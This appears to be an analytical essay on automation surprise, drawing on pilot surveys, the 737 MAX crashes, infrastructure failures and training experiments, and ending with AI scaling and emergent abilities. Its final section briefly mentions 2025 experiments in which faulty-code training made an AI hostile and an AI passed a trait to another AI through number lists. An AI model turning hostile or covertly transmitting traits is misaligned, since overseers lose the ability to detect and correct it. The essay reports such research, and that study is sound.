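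Wiener had asked pilots how far they agreed with a list of statements. In 1998, Hutchins, Holder and Hayward put 15 of those statements to pilots at another American airline for *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation*. They sent out 2,909 questionnaires and received 562 usable replies. On average, these pilots had flown nearly 12,000 hours and had trained on the 757 or its sister aircraft, the 767, five years earlier. They still tended to agree that things about the aircraft surprised them, averaging 3.37 on a scale where 3 is neutral and 5 is strong agreement. Wiener's pilots, who had less than half as much experience of automated flight, had agreed slightly more.

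The pilots in 1998 mostly rejected the statement that they misunderstood some of the modes, the settings that determine what the autopilot is trying to do. The average response was 2.48, although responses fell into two groups. Many pilots apparently thought they understood the modes and were surprised anyway. They may have understood the modes but lost track of which one was active, which would be a situational surprise, or they may have understood less than they thought.

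Each explanation has some support. Pilots who said they always knew the active mode were the least likely to report surprises, which suggests that surprises come from losing track of the mode. But Hutchins and colleagues also found a group of 105 pilots, about a fifth of those they analysed, who came close to treating the automation as "magic". These pilots thought it worked well but did not know why. They tended to have less flying time than the largest group, who were comfortable with the automation.

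An Australian survey of 1,268 pilots in the Asia-Pacific region, which the Flight Safety Foundation reprinted with Wiener's *Transition to Glass* (1999), found much the same mixture of approval and surprise. Some pilots had to enter fictitious data before the computer would process a request, a workaround that requires a fairly good mental model of the machine, at least of its quirks.

The best figures on how often automation surprises occur come from a study of 200 Dutch airline pilots. De Boer and Hurts (2017), in *Automation surprise*, estimated that each pilot had about three a year, or roughly one per 110 flights at the median of 28 flights a month. Fewer than one surprise in ten put the aircraft into an undesired state, and only one pilot reported damage. Surprises were more common among less experienced pilots, in more complex modes and during duty periods longer than eight hours.

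De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, used the same survey to study causes. In it, 180 pilots described the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?" In 89 percent of cases, the pilots had noticed the problem themselves rather than learning of it from a colleague or an alarm. Fifty-nine percent said the surprise had made no difference to their trust in the system. One pilot described a clearly situational surprise, in which an aircraft turned back towards the start of an approach after somebody had reprogrammed it. The pilot added that the reason was clear but the surprise still lasted a fraction of a second.

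Pilots could tick several causes. They blamed a system malfunction in 63 percent of the events, a wrong manual input in 24 percent and their own lack of knowledge about the aircraft's systems in 19 percent. De Boer and Dekker contrast these figures with 12 percent for excessive trust and 8 percent for poor awareness of the situation, and conclude that complacency is a poor explanation of automation surprise. But the 12 and 8 percent are shares of the 315 causes ticked, while the 63 percent can only be a share of the 180 events. Counted by event, excessive trust rises to 21 percent, about level with lack of knowledge.

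Airliner systems seldom break, so De Boer and Dekker suspect that in most of the cases pilots attributed to a malfunction, the system worked as designed and the pilot mistook its behavior for a fault. If they are right, many pilots made a small version of the fundamental surprise error by blaming a part when their own understanding was wrong. But nobody checked the individual events, and a pilot who blamed a failed sensor may have been correct. At least a fifth of the pilots must have both blamed a malfunction and reported no loss of trust, so some of them probably used the word "malfunction" loosely.

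*Recovery from startle and surprise* (Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent survey that asked a broader question. Of the roughly 3,500 pilots at a large European airline, 239 responded, and 91 percent of them had experienced startle or surprise in actual flight. That figure includes lightning strikes as well as confusing autopilot behavior, so it cannot show whether automation surprises have become more or less common since the Dutch survey.

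All these surveys miss the surprises that a pilot never noticed. They probably also understate how difficult it was to handle the surprises that ended well. Woods told Shorrock that people who adapt successfully tend to hide the problem they adapted to, often without realising that they have done anything unusual.

### Losing track of the mode

Mode confusion is the most familiar source of automation surprise, and in its simple form the operator is wrong about a detail. At Strasbourg in 1992, the pilots appear to have entered "33" to mean a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, but the automation was in a different mode, in which "33" meant a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. The crew could have understood both modes and still made this mistake. They were wrong about which mode was active, and checking it accurately would have corrected them.

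Later systems made it harder to keep track of the mode. On a simple device, the mode changes only when the user changes it. Woods and colleagues describe cockpits in which it can also change when the aircraft reaches a programmed altitude or when the system prevents an unsafe speed. Nadine Sarter and Woods found, through observation and experiments, that one of pilots' main difficulties was tracking mode changes that did not immediately follow something the pilot had done.

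During an approach to Bangalore in 1990, the automation of an aircraft that later crashed entered a mode called "open descent", in which the engines idle and the aircraft controls its speed by raising or lowering its nose. There were at least five ways to activate this mode, and three of them did not involve selecting it. The mode changed because the pilot chose a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude set earlier. Ten seconds before impact, the crew discovered what had happened, but it was too late to recover with the engines at idle.

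This surprise was situational if the pilot knew that choosing an altitude could change the mode and only failed to notice how close the aircraft was to the old altitude. It was fundamental if the pilot believed that modes changed only when somebody selected them, because the accident then refuted a belief about how the whole system worked. The account leaves open which was the case. Woods and colleagues list both gaps in pilots' mental models and displays that make changes hard to see, and treat the two as reinforcing each other.

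### Misunderstanding what the machine does with an instruction

The most direct evidence about pilots' models of the automation comes from asking pilots to explain surprises rather than count them. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe gave 202 airline pilots a questionnaire describing three of five events in which a properly working autopilot did something unexpected. They asked the pilots for as many possible explanations as they could give, and analysed 178 of the questionnaires.

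| What the aircraft did | Why | Pilots whose explanations were all acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Overshot the radio beam that leads to the runway | It met the beam at too sharp an angle to turn in time | 83% |
| Kept climbing after the pilot set a lower altitude | The autopilot had begun to level off at the old altitude and no longer responded to new settings | 49% |
| Flew straight ahead after takeoff although the pilot had selected a turn | The autopilot does not turn until the aircraft reaches a certain height | 48% |
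| Failed to join the approach to a new runway | The change left a gap in the stored route, and the computer held the last heading | 29% |
| Missed a height restriction during descent | The computer could not meet it from the aircraft's position, height and speed, and its calculations were hidden | 21% |

The pilots did well on the radio beam event because a person flying by hand can make the same mistake, so they only needed to apply a familiar explanation to a machine. The next two events have no equivalent in manual flight, where being close to the target height does not disable the control wheel. The last two depend on how the computer stores a route and calculates with it, which pilots cannot see.

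These results suggest that wrong or missing models are common and concern quite basic matters. A pilot who enters a runway change correctly expects the aircraft to fly to the new runway. Learning that the computer may accept the change and then ignore the approach affects how far the pilot can rely on every other entry. By contrast, most pilots could probably learn a minimum height for turns as one more rule, without rethinking anything.

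Flying hours, rank and the source of a pilot's training had no significant relation to performance, although Hutchins and colleagues had found that pilots with more automated hours reported fewer surprises. Perhaps experience teaches pilots what to expect without teaching them why it happens. Only about 5 percent of Mauro and colleagues' pilots rated their knowledge of automation as small, so many of them seem to have misjudged their own knowledge as well as the automation. Still, failing to explain an event on paper is weaker evidence than being surprised in flight. Some of the pilots may have flown aircraft to which the descriptions did not apply, and others may have forgotten an answer they once knew.

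### The Boeing 737 MAX

In all of these cases, a pilot could in principle have looked up the explanation. But when the 737 MAX entered service in 2017, it had a function that Boeing had left out of the pilots' manual.

The aircraft's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push it down. MCAS was active only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up. It relied on one sensor at a time, and if that sensor stuck at a high reading, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly.

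The designers knew this. They also believed that if MCAS acted when it should not, pilots would within seconds recognise a "runaway stabiliser", a long-known fault in which the tail's motor keeps running. The checklist for that fault told pilots to cut the motor's power. The designers therefore thought a separate description of MCAS was unnecessary, and in 2016 the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, agreed that the manual could omit it.

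Boeing already had some evidence against the belief. A US House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the result catastrophic. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to the unwanted tail movement without simulating the faulty sensor that would cause it, so the test pilots never faced the false warnings that the sensor would also set off.

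On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air crew in Indonesia, with an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, encountered the fault, cut power to the motor and completed the flight. They did not record in the maintenance log that they had done so. The next morning another crew took off in the same aircraft. The captain countered the nose-down movements more than twenty times while the first officer searched the handbook for the unreliable airspeed checklist. Neither cut the power, and all 189 people on board died.

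This was arguably a situational surprise. A paragraph in the manual would have described the function, and pilots would have accepted it as easily as Mrs Webster accepted that her husband might be home early. The earlier crew had also shown that the fault could be contained with a known checklist, even if nobody understood its cause.

The case for calling the MCAS surprise fundamental is stronger. The crew did not know that the aircraft had a function, MCAS, that repeatedly lowered the nose based on readings from a single sensor. On older 737s, pulling back on the control column stopped the tail from pushing the nose down, but MCAS disabled that protection. Pilots who learned in November 2018 that the manual had left out MCAS had to ask what else was missing from it.

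The MCAS case complicates Lanir's rule that no single piece of information could prevent a fundamental surprise. Pilots training on a new aircraft expect to hear about new functions, so a paragraph on MCAS would have been one more item to learn. By the time they were flying passengers, they had come to rely on the manual being complete, and the same paragraph would have shown them that it wasn't. The same fact can fill a gap in a person's model or refute the model, depending on when the person learns it.

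On 6 November 2018 Boeing sent airlines a bulletin that described the fault and repeated the checklist but did not name MCAS. Four days later it named the function in a message. It also began to rewrite the software. In December the regulator estimated that without a correction the fleet might suffer as many as 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the aircraft keep flying in the meantime.

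The bulletin had supplied the missing fact about the fault, but this did not prevent the crash of an Ethiopian Airlines aircraft on 10 March 2019. The crew met the same fault and cut the motor's power, as the checklist required. By then the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the hand wheel that moves the tail against the force of the air. They restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died.

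Boeing's surprise concerned its model of pilots. It had believed that crews with a checklist were an adequate safeguard against a failed sensor. The bulletin preserved that belief, so issuing it looks like the fundamental surprise error. The software rewrite did not depend on the belief, but it was not ready in time.

### Who can rebuild the model?

In the months between the two crashes, Boeing could change MCAS, but the pilots who had to respond to it in flight could not. Eisenberg and colleagues build a framework on this division between "modellers" and "users". A user, such as a dam operator reading a forecast, acts on what a model shows. A modeller builds the model, including its assumptions about what matters and what can happen. The user often cannot see these assumptions and may not share them.

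New information can reach a model in two ways. In Type-1 feedback, new data change the model's output but not its assumptions, the user acts on the output, and the results produce more data. In Type-2 feedback, an event shows that the assumptions are wrong or no longer suit the user, and somebody has to rebuild the model. Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, estimated American flu cases from search queries. New queries kept arriving, but they could not correct a mistaken assumption about what the queries meant. The estimates went wrong, and Google closed it as a stand-alone service in 2015.

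Eisenberg and colleagues argue that Type-1 feedback can cope with situational surprises, but only Type-2 feedback can cope with fundamental ones. They extend this claim to machine learning. The outcome of an emergency then depends on who can act before the damage is done.

| Who can act in time | What they can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| User and modeller | Agree on the problem and rebuild the model together | The map of Hurricane Ophelia's winds, corrected in 12 hours |
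| User only | Abandon the model and improvise | The Oroville Dam, 2017 |
| Modeller only | Override the automation, return to an older version or patch it | The Arizona and Southern California blackout, 2011 |
| Neither | Rely on safeguards that somebody installed beforehand | The stock market "flash crash", 2010 |

Having both people present does not guarantee a good result, because they can work against each other if they communicate badly or want different things. But the system loses some options when either person is absent, and when both are absent it can respond only in ways that somebody planned in advance.

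### Fundamental surprises or neglected hazards?

Eisenberg and colleagues present all of these emergencies as fundamental surprises. Each can also be read as a known hazard that somebody neglected.

At Oroville, the evacuation left the operators at the gates to improvise. They sent more water down the damaged main spillway, which broke it further but lowered the reservoir. It seems that the managers who had trusted the emergency spillway had the wrong model, and that the operators had to act without a modeller.

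But three environmental groups had described the hazard in 2005. They expected water to erode the hillside below the emergency spillway, and they asked federal regulators to require a concrete surface there. The regulators declined. The dam had survived earlier floods, and California was in drought for several years before 2017, so its weaknesses did not seem urgent. The main spillway broke on 7 February and the evacuation came on 12 February, so engineers could have revisited the warning during those five days. The surprise may have been fundamental for the managers, but lack of time was not the only reason the modeller was absent.

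The 2011 blackout began when a technician skipped a step while working at an Arizona substation, and a single high-voltage line near Yuma shut down. Its power shifted at once to other lines, which overloaded, and automatic protection disconnected them before operators could respond. Eleven minutes later, 2.7 million customers had no electricity, including all of San Diego, and some waited 12 hours to get it back. Federal investigators identified 27 separate issues.

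Much of this was situational. Losing one line is an ordinary event, and the investigators concluded that the network could have withstood it. Eisenberg and colleagues write that the flaws in the planning models were "unknown, underappreciated, or ignored", and only the unknown flaws were impossible to watch for. They note that operators normally have 30 minutes to deal with a lost line. That day they had 11 minutes and poor access to information about what was happening.

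However, planners seem to have been wrong to believe that many lower-voltage lines would not matter to the main grid. They had therefore left these lines out of their studies, and some of that equipment overloaded and helped the failure spread. Correcting this meant reconsidering which parts of the network to study at all, so the blackout was probably a fundamental surprise for some planners, whereas the operators mainly lacked information and time.

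On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index fell by more than 900 points, about 9 percent, in less than five minutes, and recovered much of the loss over the next fifteen. Eisenberg and colleagues say that high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, is largely credited with causing the crash. In a joint report, American market regulators gave it a smaller role and traced the fall to a large investor's program that was selling contracts worth about $4 billion. The program set its pace by trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

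Cascades of automated selling had happened before. In the crash of October 1987, the Standard & Poor's index fell about 20 percent in a day, partly because computers were programmed to sell shares as prices dropped. Exchanges later introduced automatic market-wide trading halts, but the fall in 2010 was too small to trigger them. Anyone who remembered 1987 could have described the danger, though perhaps not how quickly it would unfold.

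The regulators' report also identified a failed assumption that heavy trading means there are plenty of willing buyers. The selling program relied on this, and so did many people. For them the surprise was fundamental, even though the cascade itself was familiar. A safeguard at the Chicago exchange where the contracts traded stopped the fall by pausing trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover. This fits the framework well, because neither a user nor a modeller could have acted that quickly.

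The framework is more useful for predicting how an emergency will go than for identifying which kind of surprise it was. Eisenberg and colleagues call a surprise fundamental when somebody has to rebuild the model, so almost by definition only rebuilding can deal with it. Speed is separate from the kind of surprise, and people need time to act on what they learn in both kinds. A situational surprise that is over in eleven minutes can therefore do more damage than a fundamental one that leaves time to think.

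Time alone is not enough either. Boeing had more than four months between the two crashes, and the managers at Oroville had nearly twelve years after the environmental groups' warning. The framework only distinguishes between a modeller who is present and one who is absent, so it leaves out the modeller who is present and has time but sees no reason to rebuild the model.

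## Can people prepare for a surprise that nobody can describe in advance?

Alderson and colleagues divide coping with trouble into sensing, anticipating, adapting and learning. If nobody has imagined an event, people cannot set an alarm to sense it or write a procedure that anticipates it. All they can do is adapt when it happens and learn from it afterwards.

People can still detect some surprises that nobody described in advance, because a person with a definite expectation can notice that it has failed without having imagined why. Rankin, Woltjer and Field (2016), in *Sensemaking following surprise in the cockpit*, interviewed 20 airline pilots, some of whom tried to avoid surprises by "staying ahead of the aircraft". They kept predicting what it would do next so that they would notice small deviations early. Pilots need to understand the aircraft well enough to make these predictions,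 but they don't need a list of possible faults.

### How people recover a working explanation

Psychologists use "sensemaking" to mean working out what is going on. In a 2007 account by the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues, people fit data into a frame, an explanation that links what they have noticed. A few striking cues suggest a frame, which then guides where they look next. When something does not fit, they may dismiss it and preserve the frame, or elaborate the frame by adding a fact. They may also question the frame, compare it with others and replace it.

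Rankin and colleagues used this account to analyse 48 surprises that the pilots described. They equate elaborating a frame with Lanir's situational surprise, because the pilot updates their picture of events without changing their understanding of the system. A surprise that makes someone replace a frame is fundamental only if none of the explanations the person already knows fits. A doctor who changes a diagnosis from flu to pneumonia knew about both diseases all along, so that surprise is not fundamental.

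Reframing can fail even when the right explanation is an ordinary one. In one of the pilots' cases, a warning showed that one wing tank held 600 kilograms less fuel than the other. The captain was out of the cockpit, and the first officer concluded that fuel was leaking. When the captain came back, he accepted this, and they worked through the leak checklist and shut down a healthy engine. They never noticed that the fuller tank still held as much fuel as before take-off, which should have made them doubt the leak. The real fault was a damaged valve between the tanks. The checklist included steps to rule out other causes, but another pilot in the study complained that checklists "encourage you to keep moving, not to understand the problem."

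Sometimes a crew has to act without finding an explanation. A captain descending after a long night flight got a warning that the airspeed sensors disagreed, although every airspeed display showed the same number. Then a wind shear warning system failed, and the automation added power and began to climb. After three or four minutes of confusion, the crew stopped trying to explain what the aircraft was doing, and the captain switched off the automation and flew by hand, which they understood. Rankin and colleagues call this abandoning the search for a frame and added it to Klein's list.

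This is probably the most useful response to a fundamental surprise, because it works before anyone has rebuilt the model. But when the captain disconnected the automation, the altitude on the instrument panel went blank, and neither pilot could remember the altitude they had clearance for. Several pilots also warned against taking over too quickly, and one rule of thumb was to "sit on your hands" first. The fallback also depends on pilots having correct beliefs about the machine. On the Boeing 737 MAX, flying by hand did not protect against MCAS, because MCAS operated only during manual flight.

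*Dealing With Unexpected Events on the Flight Deck* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) proposed a model of how surprise and startle together affect pilots. A startled pilot has trouble searching for information or testing an explanation. A pilot who finds no explanation can become unable to make sense of the instruments at all, which adds to the stress and makes the next attempt harder.

### What simulator experiments have measured

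Pilots normally practise emergencies that they know are coming. In *The Effect of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance*, Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) had 20 airline pilots practise recovering under predictable conditions from a stall, in which the wings lose lift because the air meets them at too steep an angle. The researchers then tested each pilot with an expected stall and a surprising one. The pilots had significantly more trouble following parts of the official recovery method when the stall surprised them.

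Researchers at Delft University of Technology and the Dutch institute TNO tested a possible remedy on 20 airline pilots in a simulated light aircraft with two propellers, which was largely unfamiliar to them. Everyone flew 14 practice runs with engine or rudder failures, for about half an hour in all. Ten pilots knew beforehand what would fail and practised one type of failure at a time. The other ten knew only that something would go wrong, and for them the researchers mixed the types of failure and varied details such as the timing and the wind.

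In the main test, the right engine began to lose power during the take-off run, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. The pilots had practised managing each problem separately, but nobody had shown them how to land with both. If they flew too slowly with too much power on the good engine, the aircraft would roll and the controls could not stop it. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four pilots in the predictable group lost control in the air. Three pilots in that group added power when the aircraft rolled, which made the roll worse.

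This is a large effect for half an hour of practice, although the researchers tested the pilots straight afterwards and did not check whether it lasted. The varied group had also been slower to identify some of the failures during practice, so an instructor who judged the two methods by how well practice went might easily have chosen the worse one.

The same pilots also faced a surprise unrelated to their practice, a fault that lowered the displayed airspeed by one knot every second. The varied group took 118 seconds on average to identify the fault and the predictable group took 136, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The groups did not differ significantly in how surprised they were or how well they understood the problem. With about nine usable results per group, the test could have missed a modest benefit, but it showed no sign of the very large advantage found in the main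 test.

Later trials have had weaker results. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2019), in *Pilot Evaluations of a Non-Verbal Startle and Surprise Management Method*, used a recorded video to teach 38 airline pilots a method for managing startle and surprise. Only seven used it in a training scenario where they could have. Many of the pilots thought it did not suit the scenario or real flying.

Landman, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *Does deliberately going beyond alarms in stall recovery exercises lead to negative training?*, compared two ways of practising stalls with 40 airline pilots. Half of them slowed the aircraft until it stalled and so saw the warnings build up. The other half took over a simulation that the researchers had paused at the point where the pilots had to react. When a sudden gust later caused a surprise stall, both groups responded in about two and a half seconds. The pilots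 who had watched stalls develop pushed the nose down somewhat more gently, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. This group also felt more time pressure. A gentler push isn't obviously better, because a hard push can be a sign of startle but can also save altitude.

The most direct attempt to teach sensemaking comes from a European project on highly automated airliners. *Training Sensemaking for the Modern Flight Deck* (Mohrmann and Field, 2017; revised June 2026) describes a strategy in which the crew first gains time by stabilising the flight path, dealing with immediate threats and making a short-term plan. The crew then cycles between identifying the situation, acting on it and planning further ahead, instead of diagnosing it only once. Seven crews of two pilots learned the strategy in a two-hour session with simulator practice. Four more crews learned it and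 also had a new display of risks, and three crews had neither the training nor the display.

The training alone did not produce the intended behaviour, and sometimes produced the opposite. Crews with the display planned more for contingencies. Across all 14 crews, those that managed their time efficiently at the start and then spent longer on uncertainties and contingencies tended to perform better, but this link was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The experiment had only three untrained crews, too few to show much about whether the training made anyone safer.

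Nearly all of the test events were situational surprises.

| Test event | What pilots could have known | Kind of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| A stall, with or without a gust | Airline pilots train for stalls | Situational |
| Engine and rudder faults together | They had just practised managing each one | Situational |
| An airspeed display that reads too low | Displays can fail, and other instruments reveal it | Situational |
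| An engine that drops to idle only when the crew extends the landing gear or the slats on the wings | Airline training does not usually cover it | Possibly fundamental for some crews |

The odd engine comes from Mohrmann and Field's scenario, in which lightning damaged the controls. The crew could no longer adjust the engine with its lever, and the automatic thrust control cut out in several common modes. A pilot who believed that extending the landing gear could not affect an engine had to give up that fairly basic belief. But classifying the surprise would require knowing what each crew believed about the engine before the flight. *Startle & Surprise Intervention Training*, van Middelaar's experiment with 24 Dutch airline pilots, used a false stall, a faulty airspeed indicator and a shift in the aircraft's mass. A pilot could also describe these events beforehand.

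### Does drilling fixed responses make things worse?

Paries and Somvang warn that the more people train to follow set patterns in anticipated situations, the more an unexpected situation may destabilise them. Routines help a team because everyone knows what the others will do next. When the situation doesn't match the routine, team members lose their plan and no longer know what the others will do.

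There is some evidence for part of Paries and Somvang's claim. Rankin and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment by Casner and others, in which pilots quickly handled abnormal events that appeared in the usual training context but failed to recognise similar events elsewhere. The pilots who lost control after predictable practice at Delft fit the pattern too. But these results show only that drilled skills transfer poorly. Neither experiment compared drilled pilots with pilots who had practised less, which would be necessary to show that drill leaves people worse off.

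Drill also has large benefits, judging by NASA's figures on emergencies handled with and without a checklist. An airline would be taking a very unwise risk if it gave up its checklists to make its pilots more adaptable.

Mohrmann (2026), in *Why we need more showers in the aircraft*, argues that pilots should keep their procedures but start by assuming that they do not understand the situation, and turn to a procedure once they see that it fits. This order seems right for the fuel imbalance, where the crew had plenty of time. It is harder to apply to an engine failure during take-off, when there may be only seconds to act. Mohrmann also thinks that relying heavily on compliance erodes the ability to adapt. In his own case study, he gave pilots mindfulness training and found only tentative signs that it helped them with ambiguous situations.

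### Can anyone rehearse a fundamental surprise?

An exercise can only include what its designer has thought of. By this argument, every rehearsed surprise is situational, and training can never prepare people for the surprises that matter most. Alderson and colleagues accept much of this argument. They observe that everything in a computer model "must first exist in the imagination of the modeler", and that so far little apart from real events has produced fundamental surprise.

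The argument overlooks that a designer can know something that contradicts the players' beliefs, just as the servant in Lanir's story knew something that Webster did not. Alderson and colleagues say that an event in a game is fundamentally surprising if it seems impossible to the players beforehand and plausible once they have thought about it. Flying pink elephants would not work, because players would blame the game instead of questioning their own understanding. After a few rounds, players may also come to expect what once seemed impossible, and the same event then becomes a situational surprise.

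Alderson and colleagues propose running such games in Dystopia, a fictitious island of about 70 square miles with two large urban populations, two military bases, a port, an airport, and its own power and water systems. The island is fictitious because an accurate copy of a real base would expose that base's weaknesses to every player, but it is meant to be realistic enough for professionals to take seriously. In one planned scenario, players manage electricity during a heat wave. Demand rises with the temperature while power stations and lines become less efficient, and the power and water systems affect each other. Because decisions would take time to show results, players would find it difficult to learn these relationships by simple extrapolation.

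This was a research agenda, and Alderson and colleagues wrote that they could not be certain it would work. A player may also learn that Dystopia's water supply depends on electricity in an unexpected way and still feel sure about the base at home. The researchers hope to let experts recreate their own infrastructure on the island, which might help, but somebody has to know about the hidden dependency to build it in.

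Exercises on the real system avoid this problem. Some American military bases take part in "Black Start" exercises, in which the organisers cut off the electricity without warning. The organisers have to imagine the power cut but not what it will reveal, such as a generator that depends on a pump nobody had listed. The hospital whose computers would not restart could also have discovered its blocked files through a planned restart on a quiet weekend.

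This kind of exercise is the most likely to produce a fundamental surprise, and it seems to me the best answer to the objection. But it is also the most dangerous kind, and the one organisations have most reason to avoid. Many operators are reluctant to test a live backup because its failure could cause a real outage, and some systems can't go offline even briefly. Different owners also have to agree to take part.

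Defenders of ordinary training can reply that any surprise exercise lets people practise noticing that something does not fit and looking for another explanation, and that they can use this skill on events no trainer thought of. If so, situational exercises would prepare people well for fundamental surprises.

The pilot experiments give little support to the idea that varied practice builds a general skill for handling surprise. Such practice helped enormously with a new combination of familiar problems but had no detectable effect on an unrelated problem. According to Rankin and colleagues, Klein found that experts reason in much the same way as novices but know more, which may explain this result. If that is right, varied practice works mainly by giving people better knowledge of a particular system, and there may not be much of a general skill to train.

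Some evidence, however, suggests that people can prepare. Alderson and colleagues describe a 2011 experiment by van der Kleij and others, in which teams worked through naval command scenarios until the researchers changed what information was available. Teams trained in shared leadership did not perform best overall, but they adapted best to the change. Training in how to work together may carry over to unfamiliar problems more easily than knowledge of engines does, but one experiment with a single kind of change can't settle the question.

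A better test would first record what pilots believe about a system, then train them on events that refute one belief and test them on an event that refutes a very different one. If they did better than pilots with the same hours of conventional practice, that would be good evidence that people can learn to reframe. None of the experiments described here used this design.

### Capacity that does not depend on the scenario

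Organisations can also prepare by keeping resources that would be useful in many different emergencies. Woods calls a system's ability to stretch when events push it past its limits "graceful extensibility". A brittle system, by contrast, works well up to its limits and then suddenly collapses. In his theory, every team or component can handle only a limited range of situations, and planning cannot remove that limit. Each therefore needs some reserve, a way to notice when the reserve is running out, and neighbours that will help before it is gone.

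The hospital's armbands for mass casualties worked as such a reserve during its computer failure, although nobody had bought them for that purpose. But a reserve looks like waste when nobody is using it. Alderson and colleagues note that managers usually organise infrastructure for efficiency and reliability, which makes it less adaptable. They add that people who run large systems often do not know where their ability to adapt comes from, since testing a whole system is disruptive and expensive. A manager could therefore cut an essential reserve without realising that it was one.

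Woods's theory explains many accidents and recoveries after the fact, but managers can't use it to decide how much spare capacity to buy. Whether an organisation had enough is inferred from whether it survived or collapsed. The theory would be easier to test if someone measured the spare capacity of similar organisations before a surprise and then compared how they coped.

Software companies have more opportunities to study this because their systems fail often. In 2017, the SNAFUcatchers, a group of engineers and researchers that includes Woods, held a workshop to go through several outages in detail. Their report traced the outages to unanticipated interactions between parts that had often been in place for weeks or months. It used the term "dark debt" for such weaknesses, which nobody can see until they cause trouble. Companies can schedule work on "technical debt", the existing term among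 programmers for shortcuts they know about and intend to fix later, but not on dark debt.

The report's advice therefore concerns the people who respond. Each engineer's model of the system is partial and goes out of date as colleagues change things, and an outage shows where it is wrong. The report recommends using reviews after an outage to correct these models as well as to list repairs. It also asks companies to reduce the effort of coordinating during an outage, when everybody wants to question the people who understand the problem. The advice is sensible and comes from experienced people, but it rests on a few cases that the participants discussed afterwards. The workshop did not compare companies that followed the advice with others that did not.

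Expertise is often the scarce resource for intelligence services, and Bar argues that they should build an "intelligence contingency infrastructure" before they need it. American signals intelligence had a single Japanese linguist until 1937 and only a handful when the war came. After Pearl Harbor it could intercept more Japanese messages but had too few people to understand them, and suspicion of Americans of Japanese origin made recruitment harder. Bar thinks extra money can only slightly shorten the delay in gaining such expertise, because people need years to learn a language and a culture.

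He proposes combining two kinds of preparation. The first is to draw up improbable but dangerous scenarios and watch for signs that they are coming true. This can turn some fundamental surprises into situational ones, but only those that somebody imagines. The second is to train linguists and regional experts, who would be useful in almost any crisis in their region, including one that nobody had foreseen. Because no service can afford experts on every region, somebody still has to choose which ones to cover.

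Bar offers historical examples but no measurements. One example suggests a further difficulty, which is that imagining an event achieves little if the people who would have to act on it trust a model that excludes it. In June 2010 he presented a scenario in which President Mubarak's government in Egypt might fall. A senior American intelligence official called it highly unlikely because the head of Egyptian intelligence had given assurances that the succession was under control. Mubarak fell the following February. But Bar chose to tell this story after the event, and he does not mention how many of his other scenarios never happened.

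## Which kind of surprise have AI systems given their developers and overseers so far?

AI systems have given their developers, operators and regulators both kinds of surprise. The sudden new abilities that the public has argued about most were mostly situational surprises for the people who build the systems. A training mistake at Google and the entry of driverless cars into a closed freeway were also situational, because people had described both hazards beforehand. The clearest fundamental surprises came from two laboratory experiments in 2025. One showed that training an AI on faulty code could make it hostile in conversation, and the other showed that an AI could pass on a trait to another AI through lists of numbers.

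For each of these five cases, as for the Oroville Dam, the questions are who was surprised, what dated evidence shows they believed beforehand, whether the event fitted those beliefs, and what they changed afterwards.

### Predictable progress and sudden abilities

A language model is a program that learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. By about 2020, developers knew that the loss falls along a smooth curve as they add computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the program), so they could estimate how well the next model would predict text before they trained it.

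They could not tell from this what the next model would be able to do. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of three-digit addition by OpenAI's GPT-3. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 percent of the sums right. The version with 13 billion got 8 percent, and the one with 175 billion got 80 percent. Gopher, from the British laboratory DeepMind, made a similar jump on a broad test of knowledge. Its small versions scored under 30 percent, little better than guessing, and the largest scored 60 percent. The paper compares this to weather, where a single day is much harder to predict than a seasonal average.

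*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. If a model has the same independent chance *p* of getting each digit of a five-digit sum right, its chance of getting the whole sum right is *p*⁵.

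| Chance of getting one digit right | Average number of wrong digits | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.5 | 0.2% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 3% |
| 70% | 1.5 | 17% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 59% |

The model improves by the same amount from each row to the next. A researcher who counts wrong digits sees this steady progress, but one who accepts only perfect answers sees almost no progress and then a sudden jump.

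Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits in the same outputs, the leap disappeared. When they generated many more test questions, they found that even the small models got a few sums completely right, which a short test had missed. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, two all-or-nothing scoring methods accounted for more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities. Large gaps in size between models can also exaggerate a jump. GPT-3's rise from 8 to 80 percent spans a thirteenfold increase in size with no version in between.

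The dispute continues. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, denies that the abilities "evaporate" and calls one of the thresholds Schaeffer and colleagues used to count them notably stringent. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts their criticism of the scoring but still reports discontinuous behaviour in small models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents the suddenness of the abilities' emergence as contested.

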